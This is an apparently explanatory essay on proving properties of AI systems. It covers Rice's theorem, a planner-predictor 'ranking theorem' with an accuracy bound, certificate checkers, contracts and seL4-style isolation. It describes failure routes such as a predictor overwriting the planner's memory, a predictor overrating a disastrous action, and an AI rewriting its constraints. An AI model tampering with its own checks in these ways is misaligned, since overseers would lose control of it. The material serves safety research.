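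A payment network is a simple case of such a restriction. Suppose millions of people and trading programs pay one another, and every transfer takes from one account exactly what it adds to another. The participants adapt to each other, and nobody can predict tomorrow's balances. But the sum of all balances never changes, and we can prove this by examining only the rule for a single transfer. So even in a Complex system, a fact about the whole can follow from a local rule, provided every permitted interaction preserves that fact.

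Systems much like Conway's Life also provide some evidence. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them step by step. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that such processes can still be predictable at a coarser level of description. They built simpler grids of cells that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the original grids without the small-scale details. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophical paper on emergence, argues that computational irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability.

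The payment example is easy because anyone can see whether one transfer preserves the total. Nobody had shown that "this system still pursues its original goal" breaks down into steps in the same way, and Wilson admitted that a practical design was still missing. Verification seemed to require a system that was consistently rational and based on probability theory throughout. When Wilson first accepted this, it seemed to rule out any practical architecture, because the powerful techniques he knew were difficult or impossible to use under that constraint. They included genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, and neural networks that change their own wiring. He had since come to believe that good replacements existed, but offered this only as a personal opinion.

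When pressed further in October 2005, Wilson agreed that he had no workable theory of Friendly AI and wasn't working on one. He expected such a theory to come from years of preparatory work, and he thought the Singularity Institute was making steady progress on that work. He also observed that nobody had built a complete AGI, so neither man had a working example.

Loosemore proposed to settle the question by experiment. In passages that Wilson quoted, he suggested building many small cognitive systems, each with a motivational system distinct from its immediate goals, and watching for breakdowns as they interacted in virtual worlds. He too hoped that designers could separate motivation from intellect and study whether it stayed stable. Wilson thought the idea reasonable but the method "ridiculously unsafe", because trial and error with powerful systems could kill everyone.

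Small experiments of this kind could find unstable designs with little effort, but they would test only the situations somebody thought to try. Wilson's approach would cover every situation, but it needed an architecture he didn't have. The most capable AI systems have since come from training large neural networks rather than from the kind of design he hoped for, which so far supports Loosemore's view of where practical intelligence would come from.

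### What Rice's theorem rules out

Loosemore had no theorem to support his claim that guarantees are impossible. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, may seem to provide one. It concerns semantic properties of programs, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input, not on how its code is written. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

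The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If there were such an algorithm, someone could write a program that asked it about itself and then did the opposite, much like the sequence that defeats each of Legg's predictors. The rest of the proof shows that a perfect test for "safe", or for any other non-trivial semantic property, would also solve the halting problem:

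1. Suppose that an algorithm D correctly decides whether any given program is safe. Suppose also that a program that runs forever without output counts as safe, and let g be some unsafe program.
2. Take any program P and any input w. Write a new program Q that first runs P on w, ignores the result, and then treats its own input exactly as g would.
3. If P never stops on w, then Q never reaches the second stage and outputs nothing, so Q is safe. If P does stop, then Q behaves just like g, so Q is unsafe.
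4. D's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on w. Since no algorithm can do this for every P and w, D can't exist.

If a program that runs forever counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of g and the two verdicts swapped.

Mark Waser, another critic of Yudkowsky's programme, used Rice's theorem to argue against the hope of proving an AI Friendly. But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, not a proof about one program. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds the numbers from 1 to n, because that is a non-trivial semantic property, but the proof that a simple program does so takes only a few lines.

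That proof also contradicts a common description of these results. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. The proof about the adding program shows what the program does for every n without running it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) develops an argument like Waser's further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He infers from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI (one that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory) is undecidable. As worded, this applies a result about the class of all programs to a single program. For a single program, the question has one answer, and the difficulty is proving it. Rice's theorem doesn't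 establish whether such a proof exists.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his results allow one fixed system to be verified at one moment. If the system is finite, the question is decidable, although in the worst case the computation would be impractically long. For finite machines, the question becomes undecidable only when he asks for a single guarantee that covers every finite configuration. He wants this mainly because an AI may rewrite itself into another configuration. Whether a guarantee can still hold after an AI modifies itself is a separate question.

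In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) examined when it is logically possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. Contrary to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues, he found limits on what Rice's theorem can establish about these traits.

The theorem does mean that someone who receives a finished AI of unknown design has no general method for finding out whether it is safe. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something terrible if it finds one. Nobody can tell whether this program is safe without settling Goldbach's conjecture, which states that there is no such number. A designer can avoid the problem by not writing programs of that kind.

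Designers can also restrict themselves to a form of program that guarantees the property they want. For example, if a programming language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program in that language stops, and a simple check of the text shows whether a program follows the rule. This doesn't contradict Turing's result, because the check also rejects many programs that would have stopped. Gumbau Mezquita notes that Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, but he thinks this doesn't help because safety concerns what a system does. In this example, though, a property of the text guarantees a property of the behaviour.

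Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for this one-sided kind of assurance, a procedure that declares an AI safe only if it is. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a procedure, because the procedure may reject some safe systems. But it might reject every system capable enough to be useful. Wilson left open whether any highly capable program can be proved safe in this way, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question.

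### Checking a proof and understanding it

One of Yudkowsky's online critics accepted that a superintelligent AI might be subject to rigid restrictions, but argued that no human could understand a proof of them. The critic reasoned that while the AI is still choosing between X and Y, it regards both as open, so it would reject any supposed proof that it will never do X, and that if even the AI can't accept the proof, humans, who are less intelligent, certainly can't understand it.

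The first step confuses two senses of "open". An AI may regard X as open in the sense that it would do X if it had a good enough reason, while knowing that it will never have one. Most people can imagine killing a stranger and still be almost certain that they never will. The AI could also analyse its own source code before learning whose it was, and finding out wouldn't make its conclusions false. Logical difficulties do arise when a system reasons about its own proofs, but they don't come from the feeling of having a choice.

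The critic also argued that a chess program limited to legal moves isn't intelligent, because an intelligent player could consider cheating. This may be a fair objection to restricting an AI to a fixed list of actions. Wilson instead wanted to restrict what the system optimises for, which leaves it free to consider any action.

Checking a proof doesn't require understanding it, so the second step is mistaken. In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Checking a line only requires comparing strings of symbols, so a computer program can do it without understanding the subject. A ten-billion-line proof that passes is as reliable as a ten-line one. People can't reliably check a proof that long, because someone who misjudged only one line in a million would make about 10,000 mistakes. Chip designers, who can't patch a chip's circuits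 after it is sold, therefore use proofs that people guide and machines check.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. It may be impractical to find the two prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits, but a computer can quickly multiply the factors once someone supplies them. An AI could similarly supply a new design and a proof about it, and people could run the checker on the proof. They wouldn't have to trust the AI or match its intelligence, because an invalid proof would fail at some line.

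People still have to understand the statement being proved, accept the axioms, and have good reason to trust the checker and the computer that runs it. A very long proof can establish a short statement. For example, the four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. A child can understand this claim, although its known proofs rely on computers to work through many cases.

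For a Friendly AI, a full statement of the theorem would have to include the goal function U, which may be extremely long. If nobody can judge whether U describes something good, the checker may correctly certify a useless theorem. The critic's objection remains strong here, but it is much weaker against a theorem about structure alone, which can state that the planner ranks actions by U without specifying what U contains.

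## How can a proof about goals leave the predictor unexamined?

A theorem about structure alone can be short enough to prove in full. Suppose that a planner has a list of n possible actions, a₁ to aₙ. It runs the predictor P on each action, and P returns a number, its estimate of how well the action would serve the goal. The planner keeps the best action it has found so far:

```
i = 1; best = a[1]; top = P(a[1])
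while i < n:
    i = i + 1; v = P(a[i])
    if v > top:
        best = a[i]; top = v
carry out best
```

These lines describe the planner completely but do not specify P. P could be a table of figures, a weather model or a neural network with a trillion learned numbers.

### Proof that the planner follows the predictor

An action's rating is the number that P returns for it. The specification requires the planner to carry out an action with the highest rating on the list. We call the claim that the program meets this specification the ranking theorem. Its proof uses the invariant that top is the highest of the first i ratings and best is an action with that rating.

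1. At the start, i is 1 and P has rated only a₁, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose that it holds for some i below n. The next pass produces one more rating. If this is higher than top, it is the highest so far, and the planner stores it with its action. If it isn't higher, the old rating is still the highest, and the planner keeps it. Either way, the invariant holds for i + 1.
3. Because i grows by one on each pass, the loop stops when i equals n. The invariant then covers the whole list, which is what the specification requires.

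If P rates three actions at 9.2, 9.8 and 2.5, the planner stores the first, replaces it with the second, and carries out the second. No step of the proof refers to P's code, so its length is the same whether P's K is a hundred bits or a thousand trillion. The proof also holds if P learns between calls or uses random numbers, because it concerns only the ratings that P returned on that run.

Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* includes the argument that calling Friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would refute. The ranking theorem refutes a narrower claim, that nobody can prove anything about what a system aims at if one of its parts is too complex to analyse. It isn't a counterexample to the broader claim, because it doesn't guarantee that the system is capable or that its goal is good.

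The program needs one change before the theorem covers the goal function U. P currently returns a finished score, so U is somewhere inside P, and a predictor that scored actions by a different standard would satisfy the theorem equally well. In a better design, P returns only the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The planner then applies U to each outcome and averages the results, weighted by probability. If P gives an action an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of one worth −5, the planner rates the action 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

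The rest of the proof stays the same, and the theorem now holds for every P and every U. This design requires P to describe outcomes in terms that U applies to, which is easy for the final positions in a chess game and much harder for the future of a city.

### What the proof still needs from the predictor

P must return an answer in time, because the loop can't continue without one. The planner can enforce this by stopping P after, say, a second and dropping the action from the list. The planner doesn't have to determine whether P would ever have finished, so the halting problem doesn't arise. It also needs something harmless to do if P misses every deadline.

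The answer must also have the right form. The usual format for decimal numbers in computers includes a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. No number tests as greater than this value, so if P returned it for a₁, no later rating could replace it, and the planner would carry out a₁ however good the alternatives were. A few extra lines of code can reject such answers, as well as negative probabilities and probabilities that don't add up to 1.

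Finally, P must not be able to alter the planner, the list of actions or U. Step 2 of the proof assumes that only the planner's own lines change best and top. If P can write to the same memory, it could put an action into best and an enormous number into top, and no later rating would replace them. Even an ordinary programming error that writes past the end of a table could have this effect. The planner's code can't protect itself from a part that can rewrite it, so protection must come from the operating system or the hardware.

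The proof guarantees that if P answers in time and in the right form, and can't alter the rest of the system, the planner carries out the action that U ranks highest according to P's predictions. None of these conditions concerns how intelligent P is or whether its predictions are true.

### Adding accuracy

To say anything about good results, we need an assumption about the quality of the predictions. Let V(a) be the true value of action a, meaning the average amount of U that it would really produce, and let P(a) be its rating. Suppose that every rating on the list is within e of the true value. If a* is the action that the planner picks and b is the action that is really best, then:

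V(a*) ≥ P(a*) − e
≥ P(b) − e
≥ V(b) − 2e.

The top and bottom lines use the assumption about accuracy, and the middle line is the ranking theorem. The chosen action is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one. The bound is 2e because P's estimate may be too high by e for the chosen action and too low by e for the best one.

Take three actions and let e be 1:

| Action | True value | P's rating | Error |
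|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The planner picks B, which is worth 1 less than A, within the permitted loss of 2. The loss can reach the full 2e in other cases. If two actions are really worth 8 and 10 and P rates both at 9, the planner keeps whichever comes first, which may be the one worth 8.

Under the same assumption, a ranking is reliable when the ratings differ by more than 2e. P rates C 7.3 below B, which is more than 2e, so C must be worse than B. The difference of 0.6 between A and B is too small to settle which is better.

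If we add an action D that is really worth −100 but that P rates at 11, the planner picks D. The result is a disaster, even though the planner works as designed and the ranking theorem still holds, since 11 is the highest rating. The 2e bound also holds, but P's error on D is 111, so e is now 111 rather than 1. The bound therefore guarantees only that the planner's choice is within 222 of the best action, which is too loose to rule out D.

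Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worried about this kind of failure when he criticised the Singularity Institute's plans. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion of his criticisms, includes the warning that an AI might have a safe, well-specified goal function but a flawed model of the world.

This can happen even when P is accurate on average. Suppose the list has 1,000 actions, and P is within 1 of the truth on all of them except D. Its average error is at most 1.11. Someone who checked 100 actions at random would miss D nine times out of ten, but the planner compares all 1,000 and picks D every time. Choosing the highest-rated action tends to select actions that P has overrated, so the bound requires P to be accurate on every action that could get the highest rating.

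Nobody is likely to prove such accuracy for a predictor that deals with the real world. Wilson described a mixed approach in which provable constraints narrow what the AI might do, and a probabilistic calculation, perhaps using experiments, shows that it will probably stay Friendly. Here the ranking theorem would be the provable constraint, and tests of P would provide the probabilities.

Wilson regarded this as a fallback in case a full proof turned out to be impossibly difficult, partly because people make serious mistakes about probability even when they use the formal theory. Such mistakes are easy to make when there are many actions. If each rating independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrously too high, a planner that compares ten million actions will almost certainly find at least one such rating.

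### Why Legg's theorem doesn't block the proof

Legg's Theorem 7.1 allows useful proofs about a system with a powerful predictor. For large n, it rules out any proof that a particular predictor belongs to Pₙ, the set of predictors that learn every sequence with a K of up to n. The ranking theorem does not claim that P belongs to Pₙ. It holds for every predictor P, and none of its conditions concerns what P can predict.

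Trying to repeat Legg's argument shows the difference. In that argument, a short program that searches for proofs would print a predictor too complex for any short program to print. Suppose the program instead searches for a proof that the planner follows some particular P. It will soon find one, perhaps for a predictor that rates every action at 0. This predictor has a short description, but the theorem doesn't require it to be powerful, so there is no contradiction.

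The ranking theorem still covers powerful predictors. If somebody installs a member of Pₙ, the planner will follow it, even though nobody can prove that it is a member. Similarly, the theorem that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even applies to numbers too long to write down. Legg extended his result to agents that maximise reward, and a planner and predictor together can form such an agent. In that case, his result rules out a proof that the agent is extremely powerful, but not a proof about how it ranks its actions.

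The 2e bound assumes, but does not prove, that the predictor is accurate. Legg's limit could apply again if someone tried to prove this for every environment up to a high level of complexity, since that would be close to proving that P belongs to Pₙ. The planner only needs its predictor to be accurate about the actions on its list in the world it inhabits, and people can gather evidence for this by testing.

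A proof that P belongs to Pₙ wouldn't establish the assumption anyway. Legg's standard allows a predictor to make any number of mistakes before it settles down, and its rating of D could be one of them. So the bound needs a different statement from the one Legg showed to be unprovable.

Goertzel raised a similar worry in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*. He pointed out that an AGI might contain more information than any set of axioms people could comprehend, and inferred that we could not understand proofs about many of its interesting properties. This is plausible for properties that depend on all that information. But the ranking theorem depends on a few facts about which of two numbers is larger, and the information inside P doesn't affect those facts.

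### Legg's abandoned argument

Legg had also tried to show directly that nobody can prove an AI Friendly. He published *Friendly AI is bunk* on his blog on 9 September 2006 and *Unprovability of friendly AI* six days later. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) cite both posts in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* to support a different point, that Friendliness is harder to define formally than it may seem.

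Ten years later, the blogger who had concluded from Legg's paper that the first superintelligence would probably appear by luck wrote that Legg had thought he had a sketch of a proof in this attempt, but that it turned out not to be solid. The blogger still suspected that somebody might prove such a theorem. He also explained that the sketch was independent of the results on prediction that Legg later published, so its failure doesn't weaken them.

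From the outline of the sketch, one of the blogger's readers took the main argument to be that a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, which Gödel-style results rule out. Proving "X and Y" does prove X, but proving "if X, then Y" does not. The reader therefore suggested looking for proofs that assume an AI is powerful and show that it is safe.

The ranking theorem and the 2e bound both have this conditional form, but neither assumes that the predictor is powerful. The ranking theorem holds for both weak and powerful predictors. The 2e bound assumes that the predictor is accurate about particular actions, and a predictor that is powerful in general can still be wrong about one of them.

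As an example of such research, the reader mentioned a proof about imaginary agents that can tell whether any program will stop. The proof shows that two identical agents of this kind cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they can read each other's code. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The reader hoped that results about such agents would carry over, with some caveats, to real AIs, which must be less powerful. This doesn't follow automatically, because a proof may rely on knowledge that a real system lacks. The blogger replied that he still saw a big gap between proofs about simple agents in simple games and a proof of Friendliness for a full AGI, though he later became more optimistic.

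### Is the guarantee too weak to matter?

A theorem that remains true even when the system chooses D may not seem worth proving. Goertzel had some sympathy with this view, since he was interested in a proof about an AI's internal workings mainly as a step toward a proof about physical outcomes. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could guarantee Friendliness at all. They said a proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of Friendliness and, if it depended on the physical environment, a formal description of that environment.

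The ranking theorem mostly avoids these obstacles by leaving them to be solved separately. It requires no new mathematics, although a version for systems that rewrite themselves might. It doesn't need a definition of Friendliness because it holds for any U, and P supplies the description of the environment. Somebody must still find a good U and check whether P is accurate.

The theorem rules out hidden exceptions in the planner, such as a chess program's playing to win except after one rare sequence of moves. If a system that meets the conditions does harm, the fault must lie in U, P or the list of actions. Testers can concentrate on P because they don't have to test the planner.

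A correct planner with the right goal can also have a reason to improve its predictions. Suppose a safe action is worth 10, while P gives a risky one a 90% chance of being worth 12 and a 10% chance of being worth −100. The risky action is worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8 on average. Suppose also that a test would reveal the risky action's outcome in advance, but running it would subtract 1 from the total. The planner could then take the risky action when it would be worth 12 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 10.8. This is more than the 10 from the safe action alone, so the planner ranks the test first without needing to be programmed to be curious or careful.

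A planner with the wrong U would also run such tests, but better predictions would only help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The benefit also depends on whether P represents its own uncertainty. If P assigns D a value of 11 with certainty, the planner has no reason to test anything.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that the ranking theorem proves safety. The theorem still has some use, because a good goal and accurate predictions help little if the planner ignores them.

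### Systems without separate beliefs

A guarantee about what an AI does "given its beliefs" also assumes that its beliefs are separate from its goals. In the program above, the beliefs are in P and the goal is in U. Hibbard made a similar division when he defended his use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it reward. In *Reply to AIRisk* he described it as simply a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and he pointed out that Yudkowsky makes the same separation. But this framework separates the reward from the agent that learns to obtain it, and doesn't require the trained agent to contain a separate predictor and planner.

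If we could attribute beliefs to a system however we liked, the ranking theorem would be true of every system. Take a program that always carries out the third action on its list. We could say that it "believes" the third action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, so that it always picks the action it rates highest. We could describe any program in a similar way, including a broken one. The ranking theorem isn't trivial only because the ratings come from an identifiable part of the machine, where anyone can record them and compare them with the planner's choice.

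*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (SI is the Singularity Institute) argues that any actual AGI based on the institute's theories would have to differ greatly from its mathematically perfect origins, and that the proof of Friendliness might be wrong. On the first point, the ranking theorem is about the program that actually runs, however untidy P is. The second risk is smaller for a proof as short as the one above, because a machine can check it.

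The planner is harder to keep simple, because a real system can't rate every action. A robot that plans 20 steps ahead with 10 options at each step has 10²⁰ possible plans, and rating them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. The robot needs shortcuts to decide which plans to consider, and the theorem then covers only those plans. If a shortcut proposed only action C from the table, the planner would carry out C, which is worth 2, and still meet its specification. The result therefore depends on the shortcut, another unexamined part, as much as on P.

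Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to add this kind of structure to a finished AI. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the developers would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. The ranking theorem supports this view, because its proof relies on a boundary between planner and predictor that designers have to build. Training a large neural network doesn't ordinarily produce such a boundary.

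## Which designs keep complicated parts out of the proof?

Engineers built such boundaries into ordinary software and hardware long before anyone thought of using them for a Friendly AI. A compiler, a processor or an aircraft's control system often contains parts that are impractical to verify. To prove something useful about the whole system, its designers can check each answer that an unverified part gives, require every part to satisfy a contract, isolate the untrusted parts behind a small verified core, or let a simple verified guard overrule a complicated controller.

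### Checking the answer instead of the solver

In February 2020, researchers announced the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit challenge number. Finding them took about as much computing as one processor core could do in 2,700 years. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the factors, which takes a computer much less than a thousandth of a second. To trust the answer, we need only a correct multiplication program, even if the factoring software was full of errors.

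A checker is a small verified program that accepts or rejects the output of a larger unverified program, the solver. Its specification is that, for every question x and answer y, if the checker accepts y as an answer to x, y is correct. The proof covers only the checker's code. It doesn't show that the solver will ever produce an acceptable answer, so the system also needs something safe to do after a rejection.

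Most answers are harder to check than a factorisation, so the solver has to supply evidence with them. A program that does this is a certifying algorithm, and its evidence is a certificate. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two enemies share one. If the program finds a seating plan, the checker can confirm that each pair of enemies is separated. If the program answers that no plan exists, it can return a ring with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. The checker only has to count the guests in the ring and confirm that neighbours are enemies.

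Certificates can be very large. In 2016, three researchers showed that nobody can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue without some a, b and c of the same colour satisfying a² + b² = c². Their certificate filled about 200 terabytes. Checking is quick only for problems that have short evidence, and some problems have no known short evidence.

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to programs from strangers in the 1990s. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

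1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a visiting program may read only its own block of memory.
2. The program's author sends the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the code what such a proof would have to establish, and checks that the enclosed proof establishes it.
4. If the proof passes, the computer runs the program without any further memory checks.

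If the program reads entry i of a 100-entry table, for instance, the proof must show that i is always between 0 and 99. Someone who alters the code in transit gains nothing, because the owner's computer checks the proof against the altered code. Either the old proof no longer fits, or the altered program still obeys the policy. The author has to find the proof, which takes much more work than the owner's task of checking it. But the proof shows only that the program obeys the policy, and a program that stays within its own memory can still produce wrong results.

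CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, uses a checker for one of its own steps. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof that CompCert's machine code does what the source code requires. The checked step assigns the program's variables, of which there may be hundreds, to the processor's few dozen registers, its fastest storage. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at once. Finding a good assignment is difficult, and the programs that do it are intricate.

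The CompCert team left the solver that assigns variables to registers unverified and proved that a checker accepts only assignments that preserve the program's meaning. In the simplest version, the checker confirms that any two variables the program needs at the same time have different registers. If they don't, compilation stops with an error message, so a faulty solver can delay a programmer but can't produce wrong machine code. Leroy reported that an early version of the whole verified compiler took about 42,000 lines of proof and code and about three person-years.

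Experimental evidence also suggests that such proofs work. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes researchers who tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. By early 2011, they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert without finding a case where it produced wrong machine code. They had found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Random tests can't show that no errors remain in CompCert.

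A checker lets us trust a small program instead of a large one, so the small one must be simple enough to examine closely. *A “Self-Verifying” Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) presents a system in which a large theorem prover searches for proofs and a small checker checks them. The checker uses a short list of rules, such as inferring A from "A or A", and 52 axioms about the programming language Lisp. Davis also used it to approve more powerful checkers, each after a proof that the new checker would accept only statements provable with the original rules.

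### Yudkowsky's argument from computer chips

Yudkowsky (2006) relied on this division of labour in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). He was answering people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He replied that an AI that can change its goals need not have a motive to do so. The remaining danger was that it would change them by mistake.

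Yudkowsky's example was a chip with 155 million transistors. The engineer chooses the next lemma, an intermediate statement on the way to the theorem. A complex theorem prover then generates a formal proof of the lemma, and a simple verifier checks the steps. At the time, programs couldn't do the whole job alone because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Mathematicians could work out which steps to try, but they sometimes made mistakes. He suggested that an AI might combine both abilities, inventing large designs and verifying them with extreme reliability.

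Intel's work on division circuits illustrates the method. Intel set aside $475 million after a flaw in the original Pentium's divider became public in 1994. *Proof Engineering in the Large*, by Kaivola and Kohatsu, describes how the company later verified the Pentium 4's division and square-root unit. Engineers guided a theorem prover through the main argument and left the low-level steps to fully automated model checking, which examines all the states a circuit can reach. Verifying dividers has since become more routine. In 2023, engineers reported that after they split the problem into smaller cases, a computer proved a double-precision divider correct in 7.5 hours.

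But Yudkowsky's description makes these proofs sound more complete than they are. *Predicting Performance*, an article from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, explains that engineers can't reason about an entire chip, so they verify its key functions. They rely on simulation for much of the rest. The chip industry's practice is therefore evidence that a simple verifier can certify a complicated prover's work, but not that engineers can already do this for a whole system with 155 million parts.

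Even a complete proof would cover only what is in the specification. Harvard Edge's *Week 13* (2024), a set of course notes, contrasts the Pentium flaw, where the circuit didn't match its specification, with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018. The processors with these two flaws worked as designed, but the specification left out security, and an attacker could infer secret data from how long certain memory operations took.

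### Contracts between parts

A checker is suitable when a part gives one answer at a time and a computer can judge it on arrival. For parts that interact continuously, engineers can use contracts. A contract for a part M states that if the part's surroundings satisfy an assumption A, then M ensures a guarantee G. The usual notation is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, and computer scientists call the method assume-guarantee reasoning. Its simplest rule combines two contracts:

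if ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

Here "true" means that the contract assumes nothing, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system in which both parts run together.

For example, a boiler might have a temperature sensor, M₁, and a controller, M₂. The sensor's contract is that its reading is always within 2 degrees of the water's true temperature. The controller turns the heater on only when the reading is below 88 degrees. If the sensor meets its contract, the combined system therefore runs the heater only when the water is below 90 degrees.

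The proof about the controller doesn't depend on how the sensor works. The sensor could be a thermometer, or a neural network that estimates the temperature from pictures of the steam. If the owner replaces one with the other, only the sensor's contract needs new evidence. For a neural network, this evidence would probably come from tests, so the guarantee for the boiler would depend on an unproved claim. The 2e bound on a planner's losses has the same form, with a predictor in place of the sensor.

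Contracts can also greatly reduce computation. If each of two parts has a million possible states, the combined system may have a trillion, but engineers who use contracts can analyse the parts separately and examine only two million. But they have to find an assumption that is strong enough for the controller's proof and weak enough for the sensor to meet. If the best available sensor is accurate only to within 5 degrees, the designers must either accept a limit of 93 degrees or turn the heater off at 85.

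Contracts that depend on each other need more care. Suppose that two parts instantly pass on whatever number they receive, and that each part's output feeds the other's input. Both parts satisfy the contract "if the input is always 0, the output is always 0", but this doesn't prove that both outputs are always 0. Each part could keep receiving a 1 and passing it on forever, and both contracts would still hold because neither input is always 0.

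A delay and a known starting point solve this problem. Suppose that both outputs are 0 at step 0, and that each part's output at step n + 1 depends only on what it received up to step n. Each part's contract becomes "if the input has been 0 up to step n, the output is 0 at step n + 1". If both outputs have been 0 up to step n, the two contracts make them 0 at step n + 1, so by induction they are always 0.

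This repair works for promises that something bad will never happen, but it can fail for promises that something good will eventually happen. For example, if two people at a door each promise to go through after the other, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

### A small kernel that isolates the rest

A contract is useful only if the parts can't affect each other in ways it doesn't cover. The boiler's controller might share a computer with the sensor's software, and an error in that software could overwrite the number 88. A planner needs protection from its predictor for the same reason. An operating-system kernel can provide this protection. The best-known kernel with a proof that it does is seL4, Hines's example of a small critical component.

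Only the kernel has full control of the processor. Other programs need a capability, a token they can't forge, for each block of memory they use and each channel they send messages through. The designer of an AI could give the predictor capabilities for its own memory and for one channel to the planner. The predictor could interact with the rest of the system only through those two capabilities and any the designer later added. With only the first two, it would have no permitted way to alter the planner's code, the list of actions or the goal function U.

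Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs about the seL4 kernel. The first shows that the C code matches a formal description of how the kernel should behave. Others show that the binary code, which the processor runs, correctly implements the C code, and that the kernel enforces its access rules. Together, the proofs connect a statement such as "this program can't change that memory" to the machine instructions.

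Verifying seL4 took a lot of work. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor). The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. That is nearly 27 lines of proof per line of verified code. By comparison, the machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem takes about 60,000 lines.

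Designing, documenting, programming and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, or 300 verified lines per person-year. This total includes research and tools that later projects could reuse. A later estimate put the cost of critical verified code at roughly $200 to $400 a line. At that rate, the kernel's 7,500 lines would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, and a conventional system of 50 million lines would cost $10 billion to $20 billion. Isolation avoids most of this expense because the kernel's proof stays the same length whatever programs run on it, even a predictor with a trillion learned numbers.

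According to Trustworthy Systems, the proof assumes that the assembly code, which mainly handles entry to and exit from the kernel, is correct. The original proof also assumed that the hardware works, that the start-up code sets the kernel up properly, and that attached devices don't bypass the kernel when writing to memory. The group warns that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover. For example, a program may be able to learn something about another from small differences in timing, even when the kernel allows no messages between them.

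In a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military, engineers used seL4 in an experimental unmanned helicopter. Security testers were given access to one of the unverified parts of its software and tried to take over the rest. They could crash the part they controlled, but they couldn't reach the flight controls. This shows that isolation can work in a complicated machine even when most of its software is unverified. However, the attackers were humans with limited time, so the test doesn't show what a far more capable AI might find, particularly in the hardware.

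### Isolating a factory instead of a program

One advocate of formal verification suggested in 2026 that designers should rebuild parts of the economy as areas in which machines make all the decisions. They would design each area together with the AI systems that will work there, and write a precise interface between it and the rest of the world. Whereas the familiar proposal to keep an AI in a box is meant to protect people from the AI, this separation would protect the AI from the disorder of the human world, so that it could rely less on learned guesswork and more on reasoning that a computer can check.

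The main example is an automated factory that occupies a walled block of space. Its software wouldn't have to understand natural language, avoid workers or recognise ordinary objects, because the machines would follow marked paths and communicate in formal languages. People would specify which goods should leave the factory and which hazards must not escape, such as toxic gas leaking through the walls. The software inside could be incomprehensible to them, as long as a proof showed that it met this specification.

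The proposal relies on end-to-end verification, in which one proof covers many layers of a system. Suppose engineers wrote a separate specification for each department of a factory and never connected them. Two departments might interpret "finished part" differently. An end-to-end proof would fail where their interpretations conflicted, so people would only have to trust the specification of the whole factory and the assumptions about its physical foundations, not the departments' specifications.

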